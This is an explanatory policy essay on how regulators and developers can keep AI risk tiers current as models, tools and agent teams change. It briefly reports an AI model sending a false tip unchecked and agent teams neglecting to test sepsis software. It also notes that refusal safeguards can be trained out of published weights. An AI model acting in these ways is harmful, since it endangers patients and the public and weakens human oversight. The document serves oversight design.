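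Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, when someone is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do so. An overseer needs to know when something is going wrong and be able to stop it. The paper also distinguishes watching a system as it works from reviewing its record afterwards. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic's later review found the false tip, but nobody had stopped the model from sending it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* is a framework rather than a study of how well people oversee AI systems.

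A developer could directly measure how often users approve actions they should reject. With its customers' agreement, the developer could occasionally have an agent propose a harmless action that clearly exceeds its instructions. The developer would block the action whatever the user decides and record how many users approve it. Repeating this as users gain experience would show whether their attention fades.

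## Moving AI systems between tiers as they change

An AI system can outgrow its tier in four ways. Its developer may replace the model with a more capable one. Someone may give the same model new tools or better instructions, or put it to a new use. Or a customer may set many copies to work together instead of one. Developers usually announce new models, but customers often make the other changes, and neither the developer nor a regulator may notice.

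### The four sources of drift

The Remote Labor Index gives an idea of how much a change of model can matter. It measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. In Anthropic's comparison in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. A company that switched its software from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 and changed nothing else would roughly double the share of such projects the software could do acceptably.

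New tools and instructions can have a similar effect. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which people can solve every environment. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes the test's organisers, who report that the same model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models.

Letting a model write out its reasoning also affects what it can do. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that without written reasoning, models like GPT-5.5 succeed half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the older GPT-5, working as an agent with tools, succeeded half the time on software tasks that take people over two hours. The tasks were different, so the whole gap can't be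 attributed to written reasoning and tools.

The effect of new uses is harder to measure. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, match the kind of human supervision to a system's risk. One of their low-risk examples is software that processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials on its own, with staff stepping in when it flags a problem. If the sponsor later gave it the serious reports too, the same error rate could leave a life-threatening reaction unread. Earlier tests might not show how well it would handle them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, expects models' abilities to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. The best figures on added uses still come from medicine. Japanese drugs that gained new uses also gained more than five times as many new safety concerns as other drugs.

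A system can also get worse while its software and purpose stay the same, for example when a hospital begins to treat a different mix of patients. Noticing this usually requires reviewing many cases together, and Gaube and colleagues suggest that the system's designers do this review.

### Agents in teams

The clearest evidence of drift without a new model comes from teams of agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine running on the same model. In each team, a project manager split the work into eight parts and gave each to a coder. The coders couldn't message each other.

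In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no agent could meet both goals. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14. The agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

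With all five Claude models tested, teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, 36 for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. When the agents instead built a news recommender that had to trade page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted how a team would do on one task from the model's single-agent results, even with its team results on the other task.

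Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each coder kept to its own part, so teams were less likely to run the finished software on patient data, notice that it missed sick patients, or try to fix it. After the researchers adjusted for these behaviours, the single agent's average advantage shrank from 24 points to 4. This explanation worked less well for the recommender, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to combine a written safety specification with a safety lead, one agent with authority to change any file.

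The size of these gaps may not carry over to ordinary work or to other companies' models, because the tasks forced a conflict between safety and cost, and all the models came from Anthropic, where two of the researchers work. But a test of one agent is a poor basis for choosing a team's tier. In the software that Srinivasan and colleagues used, a single configuration file sets the number of agents, their roles and which of them can communicate, so a customer with similar software could change a system's risk considerably by editing that file.

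### How fast abilities are growing

When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the leading models scored under 1% when the test launched in March 2026. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard set-up and, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Fable 5.2 had reached 79%.

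Percentages are awkward for forecasting because they stop at 100. The best Remote Labor Index score doubled about four times in those 13 months, but from 41.3% it can double only once more. METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, has no ceiling. METR records how long skilled people take on each of its tasks, most of them in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. It measures how difficult the tasks are, and doesn't mean that the model can safely work alone for that long.

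In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the longest time horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, and every 130.8 days since 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for the second figure as 107 to 161 days. METR published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months, and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

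Other abilities improve at different rates from software skills. The time horizon for answers without written reasoning, for example, has doubled only about once a year since 2019. A regulator therefore needs the trend for the specific ability it is concerned about. If that ability is skill in biology, METR's software trend is at best a stand-in.

Forecasts based on a trend can also go out of date quickly. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would grow from about five hours to about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, METR had estimated 12 hours for a newer model, and Cotra, who now works there, thought her forecast was much too conservative. A regulator that had scheduled its tests by that forecast would probably have run them late.

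### Why a benchmark gain is not a risk estimate

Risk depends on how likely harm is and how bad it would be, and a benchmark score measures neither. It doesn't show who is using the model, what the model is connected to, or whether safeguards would stop a dangerous request. A higher score can also mean less risk. If an agent that prepares tax returns makes fewer mistakes, its customers are safer, though they may lose that benefit if they stop checking its work.

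The success rate that matters also depends on the danger. A hospital might need software that is right 99% of the time, but METR doesn't report time horizons at that level because measuring them would require many more tasks. Even at 80% success, time horizons are several times shorter than at 50%, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026). A criminal who can try repeatedly can manage with a much lower success rate. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of 22 attempts works. In practice, retrying helps only with some tasks. On tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

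AI systems can also perform far better on tests than at work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and software can check the answers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because the extrapolated horizons are not METR's own measurements and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. But a tier based on the benchmark could greatly overstate what a model does in an ordinary office.

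Models' judgement also seems to lag behind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Weak judgement might limit some dangers, such as a model running a long criminal scheme alone, but it offers little protection against an attack whose success is easy to check, such as breaking into a server.

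Finally, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) warns that the relationship between how long a task takes a human and how difficult it is may change for longer tasks. Going from a 20-hour task to a 40-hour one could be a much bigger or smaller jump in difficulty than going from one hour to two. A benchmark gain is therefore a good reason to retest a system for specific dangers, but a poor basis for deciding its new tier without that test.

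### Working out a retest deadline

If ability grows at a steady rate, a developer can calculate the latest safe date for the next test. Suppose that ability doubles every *D* months and that the threshold for stronger safeguards is *M* times the level measured today. After *t* months, ability is 2<sup>*t*/*D*</sup> times today's level. It reaches the threshold when this equals *M*, which happens after *D* × log<sub>2</sub>(*M*) months. If the safeguards take *P* months to prepare, the developer has to know by then that it needs them:

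*retest deadline = D × log<sub>2</sub>(M) − P*

In a hypothetical example, a model line's ability doubles every four months and the threshold is four times the measured level. The model line crosses the threshold after two doublings, in month 8. If preparation takes three months, it must begin by month 5. But if the test measured only half the model line's true ability, the threshold is only twice the true level. The crossing then comes in month 4, and preparation must begin by month 1. An error of this size always moves the deadline one doubling time earlier.

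The table repeats the calculation with measured trends, but keeps the invented fourfold gap and three months of preparation.

| Trend | Doubling time | Threshold crossed | Retest deadline | Deadline if the test understated ability by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's November 2026 update, as reported | 3.6 months | Month 7.2 | Month 4.2 | Month 0.6 |
| METR's estimate since 2023 | 4.3 months | Month 8.6 | Month 5.6 | Month 1.3 |
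| METR's estimate since 2019 | 6.5 months | Month 12.9 | Month 9.9 | Month 3.5 |
| Answers without written reasoning | About 12 months | Month 24 | Month 21 | Month 9 |

With the most recent trend, an understated test leaves about 18 days. A METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, so the developer would have to start one almost immediately. *P* should include the time for testing.

Errors in the measured level of ability matter more than errors in the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 10% change moves the deadline by about three weeks. But a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the usual spread between people, would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If true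 ability were 2.3 times the measured level, the deadline would already have passed.

The uncertainty about a single model can be even larger. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the threshold had been 48 hours, four times the estimate, the model might already have passed it. A developer in that position can't calculate a useful deadline and would do better to prepare the safeguards immediately.

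The formula also assumes smooth growth, but ability jumps when a developer releases a new model. Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with more than twice the estimated time horizon. The deadline is therefore only the latest date for the next test, and a new model needs a test even if it comes out earlier. The formula works only if the threshold and the test result are on the same scale. Company thresholds are usually descriptions, such as making an existing route to severe harm much easier, so someone must choose a test to represent the threshold before anyone can say that a model is a quarter of the way to it.

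### Six designs for keeping tiers up to date

The table compares six ways regulators and developers can combine tests, dates and signals, each in its strongest reasonable form.

| Design | Error | Gaming | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tiers, with review dates set by the retest formula | A wrong tier lasts until the next review | Companies can make risky changes just after a review | Low and predictable | Up to one full interval |
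| Event triggers that measure change since the last full assessment | Misses changes that nobody listed | Companies can describe a new use as an old one | Low until a trigger fires | Short for listed events |
| Continuous risk scores, with outside audits of the data | Scores are noisy and leave things out | Companies can improve the score without reducing the risk | High to set up, lower to run | Shortest, if someone acts on the score |
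| Changes approved in advance by a regulator | Low for planned changes | Companies can write vague plans | High at the start | None for planned changes |
| Higher tier until evidence supports a lower one | Harmless systems get too much scrutiny | Companies can submit only their best results | Highest | None for protection, long for useful products |
| Strong minimum oversight for everyone | A wrong tier does less damage | A lighter tier is worth less to a company | Small per system, large in total | Short for simple harms |

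No study has compared these designs on AI systems, so the choice rests on reasoning and on what happened in medicine and banking.

Scheduled review is appealing because everyone knows the rules and can budget for them. An annual schedule, common in other industries, looks too slow for the most capable models. If their ability doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold between annual reviews. Annual review may be fine for a narrow product whose model never changes.

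Event triggers suit AI better because much of the drift comes from identifiable changes. Sensible triggers would include a new model, a tool that lets the system act on the outside world, a new kind of user or decision, and a move from one agent to several. Each new version should always be compared with the last one that had a full assessment. Otherwise, ten updates that each add 10% to a system's ability could bring it to about 2.6 times the original without ever setting off a trigger placed at 50%. Triggers also need a backup, because the cancer trials that tested them found serious problems at many sites the triggers hadn't flagged.

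A continuous score can show gradual changes that no single event would reveal, such as customers giving an agent longer and longer tasks. Developers already have the logs needed to calculate one. But a company that knows the formula can improve its score without reducing the risk, and detailed monitoring of customers' work raises privacy problems. It is probably safest to use the score to prompt a closer review and have a person decide whether the tier should change.

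The FDA's change control plans allow advance approval of changes to medical devices, and this approach could extend to agent teams. A developer might test teams of up to nine agents with a designated safety lead, then get approval for that arrangement. A customer who wanted 50 agents, or no safety lead, would need a new assessment.

Starting every system in the higher tier gives the best protection against a dangerous system that looks harmless, but regulators may not have the capacity to do it. In the earlier example of 1,000 AI systems, the regulator had the capacity for 170 thorough checks. If all 1,000 systems started in the higher tier and each check took the same effort, the regulator would need almost six rounds to check every system once. The approach is much more practical when applied only to the few developers that train the most capable models.

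Strong minimum oversight protects people even when a system is in the wrong tier. Action logs, a way to stop the system, incident reports and random checks would help with many of the failures that AI agents have already caused. But minimum oversight can't replace the upper tier. Testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon takes specialists, and there aren't enough of them to examine every low-risk system, such as a chatbot that answers questions about train times.

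Combining the designs is attractive because their weaknesses differ. Minimum oversight could cover everyone, event triggers could prompt most retests, and the formula could set the deadline for each. The most capable new models would start in the higher tier, and makers of narrow products could use advance approval. A combination costs more to run and is harder to explain, so a small regulator might reasonably begin with the minimum checks and a short list of triggers.

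### Why moving up should take less evidence

Suppose that leaving a dangerous system in the lower tier does damage *L*, and putting a safe one in the higher tier wastes *C*. If *p* is the chance that the system is dangerous, the lower tier has an expected cost of *p* × *L* and the higher tier has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. The higher tier is the better choice whenever:

*p > C ÷ (C + L)*

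If a missed danger is nine times as bad as wasted scrutiny, a regulator should move a system up a tier once the chance of danger passes 10%, and move it down only when more than 90% confident that the system is safe. A worrying test result might be enough to move a system up, but moving it down requires enough good evidence to justify that confidence.

A system placed in the wrong tier is easier to reclassify if that tier is too high, because the extra checks produce evidence that a lighter tier lacks. Evidence for a downgrade needs more scrutiny than evidence for an upgrade, because companies have a reason to supply it and can repeat tests until they get it. Suppose a dangerous system has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If its developer can take the test ten times, with independent results, the chance of at least one pass is about 40%. A regulator should therefore require developers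 to register tests before running them and to submit every result, and should have someone else repeat the decisive tests.

This asymmetry costs money because some safe systems are moved up by mistake. If 50 of 1,000 systems have become dangerous, and a sensitive signal correctly flags 45 of them but also flags 10% of the 950 safe ones, the regulator would move up 140 systems, 95 of them safe. If a year of heavier oversight costs £50,000 per system, the false alarms would cost £4.75 million, or about £106,000 for every dangerous system moved up. These figures are invented, but false alarms will usually outnumber correct ones when dangerous systems are rare.

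If a faint warning is enough to move a model to a higher tier, its developer has a reason not to look for warnings or write them down. Useful products may also reach people late, including ones that would prevent harm, such as software that spots sepsis early. Regulators could make a move to a higher tier provisional when the evidence is weak. The extra checks would start immediately, but the regulator would have a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, to confirm the new tier or reverse it. A regulator without enough staff to meet such a deadline would need some other limit, because automatic reversal could return a dangerous system to the lower tier without anyone having examined it.

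### Separate thresholds for entry and exit

With a single threshold, measurement error can move a system near the threshold back and forth between tiers. Suppose a risk score of 70 puts a system in the higher tier. If the system's true score is exactly 70 and the typical error is 5 points, each test result is equally likely to fall on either side. Over 12 monthly tests, the result would change sides 5.5 times on average. The company would keep installing and removing safeguards even though the system's true risk had not changed.

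Separate thresholds for entering and leaving the higher tier prevent this. The system might enter at a score of 70 but leave only after two consecutive scores below 60. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a system with a true score of 70 has about a 2.3% chance of scoring below 60 on any one test, and about a 1 in 1,900 chance of scoring below 60 on both tests in any given pair. The gap has to be large compared with the measurement error, so a less precise test needs a wider gap.

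The entry threshold also has to be below the dangerous level, to leave time for preparation. If ability doubles every 3.6 months and preparation takes three months, the threshold should be about 56% of the dangerous level. If the test could also understate ability by a factor of 2.3, as in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the threshold should be about 24%. Google DeepMind's early-warning thresholds serve the same purpose, though the company doesn't derive them this way.

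A company could fairly object that separate thresholds treat systems with the same score differently. If two systems both score 65, one may be in the higher tier because it once scored 71, while the other stays in the lower tier because it never passed 69. The old score is some evidence that the first system is riskier, but that evidence weakens as both systems change. Fully assessing both against the same standard after a year or so would limit the unfairness.

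A model's score on a dangerous ability seldom falls by itself, so most downgrades will depend on changes to the system's deployment or on better testing. The developer may have removed a tool, restricted who can use the system, or added an effective safeguard. A better test may also show that the earlier one overstated the danger. The regulator should record which of these reasons justified the lower tier, because the system should return to the higher tier if that reason no longer holds. For example, a system that moved down because it lost internet access should move back up on the day a customer restores that access.

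### Released weights

Moving an AI system to a higher tier helps only if someone can still apply stronger safeguards to it. Nobody can recall published weights, so even if a regulator formally moves such a model to a higher tier, anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards.

Outside evaluators may have little time to assess a new model before its weights are public. The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtered model kept about five-sixths of the improvement. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, 12 days after the release. An outside group that needed one to two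 weeks for an evaluation, as METR does, could barely have finished one by then.

Filtering the training data has an advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because a model taught to refuse still has the ability, and users can often train the refusal away. If the model never learned the material, users have to supply it. But some users can do that, and others can connect the model to better tools, so the model will probably exceed its publication-day score at some point.

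A decision to publish weights therefore has to allow for everything people might do with them later. Suppose that better tools and further training double a published model's ability every year, and that people keep using it for three years. Its ability would grow eightfold, so by the same reasoning as the retest formula, the developer should publish only if the measured ability is below one-eighth of the dangerous level. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the real growth, which is a reason for a wide margin. Developers could also offer the model through their own service for several months first, while they can still withdraw it.

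The best argument against such caution is that withholding a model achieves little if people can already download an equally capable one. Published weights also let independent researchers study a model, and let hospitals or small companies run it without sending their data to the developer. The argument about withholding applies only partly to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which led the open-weight models on one independent index on 3 December (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*), because a model that is ahead of the others may add a new danger. And if each developer compares its model only with the latest one published, many small increases in risk can add up to an increase that nobody would have approved in one step.

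After a model is published, oversight has to move from the model to the people and companies around it. A regulator can set tiers for the services that host the model and the products built on it, and can warn the owners of vulnerable computer systems so they can fix the weaknesses before attackers use them. These measures will not cover someone who runs a private copy at home.
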